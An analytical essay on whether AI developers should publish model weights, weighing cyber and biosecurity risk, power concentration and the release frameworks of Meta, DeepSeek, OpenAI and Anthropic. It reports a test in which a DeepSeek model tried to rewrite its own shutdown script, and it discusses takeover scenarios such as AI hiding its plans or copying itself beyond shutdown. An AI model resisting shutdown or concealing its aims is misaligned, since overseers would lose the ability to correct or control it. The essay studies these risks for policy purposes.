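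The best evidence from real software comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Mosk compared 13 participating organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to those firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the benefit was that defenders found many more flaws without attackers exploiting more of them.

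This supports giving strong models to defenders, but attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so the results cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights. They do show the drawbacks of selective access. The excluded firms had to use weaker models, as did independent researchers who are paid for finding flaws. Researchers who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' code. Open weights would have helped these firms and researchers, but also the attackers.

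Zuckerberg and Nvidia both cite the Hugging Face break-in as proof that defenders need open models. Zuckerberg describes companies using them to patch vulnerabilities, and Nvidia credits GLM-5.2 with helping contain the intrusion. Hugging Face reported using the model to analyse the attack, and said a further benefit was that the stolen credentials in the log never left its own machines. It recommended that defenders have such a model ready in advance, and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

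*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that defenders who use open weights avoid a supplier's fees but must pay for computers, engineers and checking. If a cheaper model reports more flaws that don't exist, checking them may cost more than the model saves.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates the groups that such arguments tend to combine. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software have to wait. Suppose a group acquires a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and publishing the weights raises its chance of having the ability by that amount. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated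 attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give these results after one year:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | Increase if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | 0% | 100 percentage points |

With these numbers, publishing helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but helps opportunistic attackers most. The overall effect depends on how much damage the opportunists would do and how well the defenders would use the model.

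Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards, even ones that experts can remove, was the best policy in 43.6% of them. Giving selected defenders a head start before publication was best in 31.3%, keeping the model behind a controlled service in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed. With a wider range of assumptions, publishing with safeguards barely beat the controlled service, by 33.4% to 32.3%.

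A controlled service might cause a large loss if someone breached it or captured it politically. As Commey increased the assumed size of this loss, the share of cases in which control was best fell from 25.8% to 12.7%. So people who agree about the threat from hackers may still disagree about open weights because some trust the provider less.

### Whether it favours defenders in biology

The claim is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this objection in his reply to the letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

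Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but a single pandemic could make that change too late.

His other proposals are more convincing. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and to approve new treatments faster. Like the safeguards Brooks has in mind, these measures would work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. They would justify publishing the weights of more capable models only once they were in place, so a government that wants frontier models to stay open has reason to start with controls on the companies that make DNA to order.

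## The case for withholding the most dangerous models

People who want developers to withhold some weights mostly accept that open models spread power. But they argue that certain models could help a few people kill thousands or even millions of others, and that nobody can recall such a model once it is public. In April 2026, when Anthropic alone chose which companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objected to private individuals "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. But he also warned that open models with such abilities could be even more dangerous, because users can strip out the safeguards. He wanted a public agency to oversee these decisions.

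Critics suspect that this kind of caution mainly benefits the companies that practise it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anyone who favours withholding a model therefore has to explain what would protect the public from the company that keeps it.

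### Amodei's statement

Dario Amodei published his position on open-weight models on Anthropic's website on July 27, 2026, three days after the industry's open letter. Some people had accused Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would achieve little, because the people most likely to misuse those models are not legitimate American businesses.

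Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. He wants the results to show whether open models are riskier, so that lawmakers don't have to assume they are. The month before, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that the government should be able to block a model if independent testing showed unacceptable risks.

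A rule that applies equally to open and closed models could still keep the strongest weights private, because a model may pass a test when it is hosted but fail it when its weights are released. Keeping the weights private may be the right decision for safety, but it leaves the company that sells access in control of the model. Even if the government blocked a release altogether, the developer would still have the model. Amodei's proposal concerns deployment, so limiting a company's internal use of a blocked model might require another rule.

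Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

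Withholding a model does less good if others already offer the same abilities. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web sees the same reasoning in the July letter, since a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. Anthropic's two positions are compatible, because a model that can do something new adds more risk than one that matches its rivals. But the objection explains why Amodei wants testing to be global. He thinks China might cooperate out of self-interest, at least on biological weapons.

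Amodei worries about misuse, but he worries more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. The most dangerous model, he suggests, may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. No policy on publishing weights would affect such a model. To prevent it, Amodei would stop sales of advanced chips to China and crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy some of its abilities. These measures would help American developers stay ahead, so limiting Beijing's power could leave more power with a few American companies, including his own.

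In a post on X in August, Amodei rejected the choice between giving AI to a chosen few and distributing it widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because the best models need the most computing power. Open weights help a little, he wrote, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He put more trust in fair institutions, comparing them to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He would test frontier models more strictly than weaker ones, and slow development of the very best while leaving other developers free to catch up.

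Slowing the leader would address the widening gap directly. But that would take a government strong enough to restrain the leading companies, and such a government could also abuse its position. Amodei accepts this, writing in June that AI may soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks on its power.

### How many people an open model might kill

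Amodei does not estimate how many deaths withholding would prevent. Greenblatt attempted this in 2025, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had it. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so such models might cause no pandemic in most years and one that kills millions in a rare bad year.

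He based the estimate mostly on pandemics like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be:

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

This is less than a third of his figure. Pandemics the size of COVID-19 would kill an average of 100,000 people a year only if the added chance were about 0.33% a year, which is more than three times 0.1%, not "somewhat" above it. The chance could stay at 0.1% if the average pandemic killed 100 million people.

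A few extreme cases could raise the average that far. For example, a 0.2% chance of a pandemic that killed 30 million people would contribute 60,000 expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance of one that killed 400 million would contribute the other 40,000. Greenblatt does think rare, very large disasters account for much of the expected harm. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many people who are even slightly competent want to commit such an attack.

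Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. An extra risk of 1.2 percentage points would produce Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths if the average epidemic killed about 8.3 million people. However, the experts were forecasting the effect of the ability itself, whether or not anyone published the weights.

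They also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and their median estimate was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if governments required frontier models to stay closed, companies protected them against jailbreaks, and firms that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from closed weights. Greenblatt thinks better DNA screening alone could remove most of the risk from amateurs. If so, governments could prevent many of the deaths without withholding any models.

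### Why Greenblatt might still accept some releases

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To match that, open weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to economic output beyond what the same model would add as a paid service. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large. On this comparison alone, developers should withhold the model.

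But Greenblatt is more worried about later, far more capable AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which humans lose control of AI systems, at roughly 30%. Averaged over all outcomes, he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models could reduce this danger by helping outside researchers study safety and by making the public more aware of AI.

Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open models could offset 100,000 deaths by reducing the later toll by only one part in 16,000. Greenblatt does not present this calculation, but it shows how a small benefit could outweigh a large harm. However, nobody can measure so small an effect or even be sure of its direction, which weakens the argument. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models might also help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thinks would probably be harmful.

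One reader objected that safety researchers had rarely used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers could then publish only small models, which reach dangerous capabilities later than large ones, and still preserve most of the benefit to safety research. Greenblatt himself says that the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

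He does not recommend releasing models that help amateurs make bioweapons, and describes the harm they would do as "a large tax in blood". He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it released them without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. But he also thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against these releases. He would rather they pressed companies to keep their existing safety promises and be honest about the risks.

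He thinks publishing a model would probably do more harm than good once it can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or can survive and spread without human help. He tolerated earlier releases because they might reduce the risk of a takeover, whereas these models might increase it. A model that accelerates AI research could bring the systems he fears closer, and people might be unable to shut down one that copies itself from machine to machine. He might reconsider if researchers largely solved the problem of making AI do what people intend.

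Greenblatt says little about who would restrain the companies that keep these models. He thinks public awareness of AI reduces the risk that someone uses it to stage a coup, and open models contribute to that awareness. But his higher thresholds would end open release just as the leading company's models began to speed up its own research, which is when its advantage could grow fastest. He proposes no substitute for the check that the public would lose.

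### Opening weights in stages

Withholding models would concentrate less power if it were temporary. On July 31, 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, proposed a way to do this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Under the proposal, the decision to publish a model depends on how dangerous it is without its guardrails and how well prepared the rest of society is. Preparation improves as software companies fix flaws and defenders develop better tools, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe to publish later.

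The developer would start with restricted access, for instance by vetting defenders, monitoring use or offering fine-tuning on its own servers. It would widen access as evidence of safety accumulated, always choosing the most open option the evidence supported. The company is studying whether developers can remove specialised dangerous knowledge from a model without weakening its general abilities, but does not treat this as an established solution. It has published the weights of its own model, Inkling, after tests suggested little added risk over existing open models.

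Thinking Machines shares the critics' fear of concentration. It warns that without strong open models, the skills needed to train and deploy AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Staged release also has an advantage over a fixed threshold, because a constant delay would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month delay would hold the lead at 3.2 times.

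In biology the delay might be much longer. If society needed three years to prepare for a model's biological abilities, the leader would be about 1,000 times ahead by the same calculation. Task length is a poor guide to ability in biology, so this figure only illustrates how much the value of a later release depends on the delay.

Thinking Machines says the stages must move quickly enough for defenders to learn something useful, but it sets no deadline and lets the developer judge the evidence. A company that profits from exclusive access could always find a reason to wait. Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI released that model nine months later but kept its successor, GPT-3, closed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the GPT-2 decision as an early sign of OpenAI's retreat from fully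 open releases.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each model to one of three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Researchers and businesses could use more capable ones under conditions that tighten as capability increases. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would not be downloadable. This would stop companies from judging their own models, but the public would still depend on those bodies and the organisations they approved.

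Toh and Jain also want a limit above which nobody should build or deploy a model, whatever the access rules. Unlike withholding alone, such a limit would hold back the leader as well as everyone else. It would work only if it also applied to models that governments build for themselves.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects open-weight models to be banned after a hack or a small terrorist attack, but he would not ask for the ban now. He argues that people should use political influence for prevention only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its plans until it was ready to win, but not of criminal hacking, because he expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses.

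Bioterrorism is a harder case. Alexander finds some comfort in its history, since the median attack by people not working for a state has killed no one. He also argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack would therefore probably be small.

The best objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may attempt an attack between the point when AI makes attacks twice as effective and the point when it makes them roughly 1,000 times as effective. If AI doubled the effectiveness of attacks every 3.6 months, that increase would take nine doublings, or about 32 months. If attempts happened at random once a year on average, the chance of no attempt in that period would be about 7%. If they happened once a decade, it would be 76%. Alexander thinks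 AI will make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm governments first in any case.

Another problem with waiting is that a ban cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. This matters less if the first disaster involves a fairly weak model, as Alexander expects, but each new release adds risk. Shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the chance of regretting the release was about 10%, and the chance that it was a serious mistake was about 2%. If ten releases each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be about 18%, and more capable models would presumably be riskier.

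Among those who expect open release to become too dangerous, Alexander comes closest to conceding that restricting it would leave too much power with a few companies. He writes that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". He believes people could stay free without open weights, but that there are fewer ways to do it and they are harder. Waiting to restrict open release would at least keep open models available for now.

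But if he is right about the panic, governments would end open release in a hurry, with little thought for which companies still had the strongest models. Rules drafted before the disaster would be more likely to limit what those companies could do with their models.

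## What developers have committed to in writing

The argument against relying on open weights depends on developers withholding the weights of any model above some threshold. Meta and OpenAI have made a weaker promise, to hold back a dangerous model until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model can meet that condition when hosted but not when its weights are published, so the promise can keep weights private even without mentioning them. The Chinese company DeepSeek sets a separate standard for open weights, but defines it relative to other companies' models, so the standard changes as those models do.

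### How Meta rewrote its thresholds

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 (Meta, 2025) and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 7, 2026. Under both, Meta rates each model by how much it would help someone carry out a threat scenario, meaning a way of causing a catastrophe such as a biological weapons attack.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
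| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
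| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Deploy. |

In Meta's definitions, a model uniquely enables an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor" in it, and substantially contributes if it is "a material factor". If a small group could eventually make a toxin using textbooks, and a model saves them a year, the model substantially contributes but doesn't uniquely enable the outcome. More models fit the newer wording, "substantially contributes", so the change tightens the framework.

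Meta has tightened its rules on development more than its rules on release. In 2025 it already refused to release a model that gave significant uplift, which seems little different from the current standard of a substantial contribution. But it restricted further development only when a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. It now does so if further development could substantially contribute to one.

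Meta loosened its pledge to stop development, though by less than the new label suggests, because both versions let it resume work on a critical model. Under the first, Meta would pause work, look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe and, if it found none, keep work paused until it had adequate mitigations. Under the second, it continues only once it has put safeguards in place and validated them. The second version is looser on access and acceptable risk. Meta used to limit access to a critical model to "a small number of experts", and now promises only heightened access controls. Its summary table lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it does not define, although the explanation below the table requires a reduction to moderate risk or lower.

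"Do not release" was never absolute either. Under the 2025 version, Meta's staff were to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which Meta could release it. The 2026 version states this explicitly.

Other revisions make it easier for a model to reach a threshold. One 2025 scenario involved breaking into a fully patched company network that followed best security practice. The 2026 equivalent involves a network with security typical of its kind, provided that the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Typical networks are easier to break into, so a weaker model could reach the threshold.

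The second version of Meta's framework also covers more models. The first covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones anywhere, so it could have exempted a model a few months behind, which is the kind companies most often publish. The second also covers any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train.

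Meta's 2025 safety framework said the company intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The new version drops that promise. It still praises the transparency that comes from sharing weights, but only where sharing them is consistent with the framework's procedures. Zuckerberg's promise four months later to resume releasing some open models therefore went further than the framework did.

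### How Meta would judge an open release

Meta counts publishing a model's weights as one kind of deployment, alongside internal use, release to vetted outsiders, trials on a small share of users and wide release in its products. The same risk levels apply to all of them, but Meta tests for a more capable attacker when it plans to publish the weights. It assumes that with any release, attackers can send the model requests and try jailbreaks, but that they can retrain it only if the weights are published. Before publishing, Meta would therefore train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

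In cybersecurity, testers start with simple hacking exercises and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it as planned until testers have tried harder exercises. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model takes over a realistic corporate network without triggering an alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

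Suppose a model solves 70% of the simple exercises as it stands and 78% after further training on hacking. Meta could offer it as a service without more tests if customers could not fine-tune it, but would have to run the harder tests before publishing the weights. If those tests showed that the model was capable of a serious attack, Meta could publish the weights only with mitigations strong enough to bring the risk back to moderate. Removing dangerous material from the training data might achieve that, but having the model refuse dangerous requests would not.

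Meta has no outright ban on publishing weights above a threshold, but its conditions would often amount to one if applied strictly. Its example of a standard for biology does not fit open weights well. A model above moderate risk has to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks to get round its safeguards. These scores give Meta some evidence about a hosted model but little about published weights, unless testers also try to train the refusals away. Meta reserves the right, though, to demand higher scores where the type of deployment increases the risk.

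Meta may also consider how much misuse would cost the person attempting it, and other obstacles such as access to computing power or laboratories. This could make Meta more willing to publish a very large model that few people can afford to run. Amateurs would be less able to do harm with such a model, but it would also be less useful to the ordinary people whom open weights are supposed to protect.

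Meta's Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, decides on releases. Under the first version, a leadership team approved them. In August, Zuckerberg promised to have the independent board approve the safety criteria. That would add a check, because the April text gives the board only general oversight of products and compliance.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

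DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The company remains committed to open weights and wants to preserve their benefits while managing the risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

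DeepSeek judges the hosted version of a model separately from the weights, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. In each area, its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. They test a model intended for open release with the server-side safeguards switched off. In Concordia AI tests described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

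DeepSeek then compares the model with the best open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. Based on the result, it places the model in one of three tiers, L1 to L3. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek does this separately for each area of risk. A model that is mediocre overall but exceptionally good at biology could therefore be in L3 for biology and L1 for everything else.

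Suppose that in one area the best open model scores 60 on some test and the best closed model scores 80:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Example score | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | 55 | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the closed frontier | 70 | An analysis of red lines, mitigations, tests without server-side safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
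| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | 82 | An analysis of red lines that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and the committee's approval |

For an L2 model, DeepSeek has to consider releasing the model in stages and prefer mitigations that keep working after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). An L3 model must stay private unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the red line, the level of risk DeepSeek would not accept, by a comfortable margin. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

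Outsiders will find it hard to check whether an L3 model has an adequate margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses. The company does promise to publish its main findings and its reasons for the release in a statement accompanying each model.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and product development. The company can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them, and it keeps its evaluators separate from the people who manage releases. But the committee includes people from the teams that build the models and turn them into products, who may want to see them released.

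### What happens when the frontier moves

If another company then launches a closed model that scores 95, DeepSeek's model, which still scores 82, falls below the frontier and moves from L3 to L2. DeepSeek could publish the weights after meeting the L2 conditions, without demonstrating the documented margin. L3 may therefore mostly delay release for a developer that has only just caught up with the frontier.

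A release by another open developer would lower the requirements further. If someone published the weights of a model that scored 85, DeepSeek's model would fall to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. The marginal risk of a model that scored 82 would then be small, but if many developers reason this way, one careless release makes it easier for all of them to publish. But according to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators must record a model's contribution to the cumulative risk as well as its marginal risk, which might lead them to stop such a release.

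Suppose the best closed model improves by 15 points each generation and open developers can always build one 10 points behind it. A relative threshold lets developers publish any weights that score below the best closed model, while a fixed threshold of 75 means nobody may publish weights that score higher than that, even as closed models improve.

| Generation | Best closed model | Best model open developers can build | Best published model, fixed rule | Best published model, relative rule |
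|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 125 | 115 | 75 | 115 |

In the first generation, the two rules produce the same release. By the fourth, the leader is 50 points ahead under the fixed rule but still only 10 ahead under the relative rule. The earlier task-length calculation gives the same pattern.

If every developer used a relative threshold of this kind, the second premise of the argument against relying on open weights would be false. Open models would always trail the leader, but they would keep advancing. They might still be too far behind to check the leader's power.

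DeepSeek's rule is only partly relative, because an L2 model also has to pass the red-line analysis. DeepSeek has said that it will not publish a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If the red line in the example corresponded to a score of 105, the fourth open model would have to stay private even though it was 10 points behind the frontier. Open models would then stop improving, as they do under a fixed threshold, but later. Without numbers for the red lines, nobody outside the company can predict when.

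DeepSeek compares against only the closed models that customers can use, so a model that a company reserves for its own staff does not count. Suppose the leading company sells a model that scores 95 and keeps one that scores 125 internal. An open developer whose model scores 100 would be in L3 and might have to withhold the weights, even though the leader's internal model was 25 points ahead. The rule keeps open models close to what the leading companies sell, which may be far behind what they have. Safeguards on the hosted models could widen this gap, because a model that refuses to answer questions about hacking may seem less capable than it is.

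Some rules, such as Reflection AI's standard for its Beam model, compare a model only with other open models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is already free to download. If all open developers published only under such a test, their models would stop improving in dangerous areas, as they would under a fixed threshold, unless somebody broke the rule. DeepSeek's second tier avoids this by allowing a model to surpass the best open one.

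People who worry about pandemics have good reason to dislike relative thresholds. If the best closed model could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, a slightly weaker model might too, and a relative rule would let developers publish the weaker model unless it crossed a red line.

### Why the baseline matters

A threshold that sounds fixed can drift upwards if testers measure uplift against whatever tools people have at the time. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% can with today's open models, and 25% can with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the tools of 2021 but only 5 over today's open models, so it looks fairly harmless if testers use today's models as the baseline.

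OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this drift for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays the same when other companies publish capable models. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, relative to the 2021 tools, in making a known biological or chemical threat.

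A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one (Anthropic, 2026). In April 2026, the company clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity.

Meta made a similar change between its two versions. The 2025 version considered only catastrophes that people could not cause with "existing tools and resources", which would include open models that others had already published. The 2026 version specifies that these tools exclude general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer gives Meta a reason to take a catastrophe off its list. But Meta still defines uplift studies as experiments in which the comparison group may use existing AI models. As other models improve, a new model could look safer in those studies even though the threshold has not changed.

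A threshold with a fixed baseline can still be hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. How a threshold works in practice may depend as much on how the developer treats doubtful cases as on the wording.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

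OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including California's frontier AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. These require OpenAI to explain how it manages severe risks, but the company defined the tiers itself.

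Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model unless safeguards reduce its remaining risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI chooses those safeguards partly according to the model's "release and distribution strategy", a phrase that would cover open weights, although the framework's risk tiers and rules on safety mitigations never mention them.

OpenAI also promises to protect "unreleased model weights" with measures such as encryption and access controls. Read literally, this promise requires the company to guard the weights until it decides to publish them, but does not prevent it from publishing them. The barrier to open release is the rule on remaining risk.

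OpenAI does not rule out a hosted release for models that reach its highest level either. In September 2026 it rated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this rating required stronger safeguards for release. Under such a rule, a developer can sell access to a restricted version of a very capable model without releasing its weights to the public.

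Anthropic's policy now leaves more to the company's discretion than its first version did. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now publishes safety goals and reports on the risks of all its deployed models. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it.

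In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it planned for more dangerous models, most of which depend on keeping the weights private. Filters would check requests and answers in real time, other systems would look for threats afterwards, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The company also planned to plant fake weights to catch thieves. A developer that relied on these safeguards could not publish its weights, even if it had no rule against doing so.

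| Policy | Treatment of open weights | Type of threshold | Who decides or advises | Main exception or room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Tests assume that attackers can retrain the model | Fixed | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Some key terms, such as "acceptable levels", have no definition |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Separate approval, and a bar at L3 unless there is a safety margin | Relative tiers with red lines | Internal ethics committee for L2 and L3 | DeepSeek judges the margin without a numerical limit |
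| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Safeguards depend on how OpenAI distributes the model | Fixed | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | The separate *Preparedness Framework* allows changes in response to rivals |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Planned safeguards assume private weights | Fixed historical baseline for AI research | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review of risk reports | Commitments related to competitors are in a separate appendix |

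Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help oversee the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. This gives it more say over how outsiders assess the risks than Meta's April text gives anyone outside management, but being able to ask for a review does not by itself let the Trust block a release.

### How a developer could escape its commitments

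In the clearest exception, OpenAI may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). An otherwise fixed threshold therefore depends partly on what rivals do. The exception would matter most if a developer without comparable safeguards published a dangerous open-weight model, since OpenAI could then argue that strict limits on its own models no longer prevented much harm.

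Such an exception may not help the public. OpenAI could respond to a rival by selling a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions, or by publishing weights it would otherwise have withheld. Only publishing the weights would add to the open models that people can use against a powerful company. Selling the model seems more likely for a firm that earns most of its money from hosted models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company can reasonably consider what its rivals offer, but if several developers have similar policies, a single release could lead them all to relax their commitments at once.

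Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model from theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a phrase that was already in the 2025 version. This lets Meta limit its protection of a critical model because of cost, but does not permit it to publish one. If thieves copied the weights, Meta would lose exclusive control of them, but the public would gain access only if the thieves published them.

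Vague wording probably gives developers more freedom than any formal exception. Meta has to decide what makes a contribution to a threat scenario substantial, OpenAI what level of remaining risk is acceptable, and DeepSeek how large a safety margin should be. Numerical thresholds would make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company had changed its standards, although the company would still have to choose the tests.

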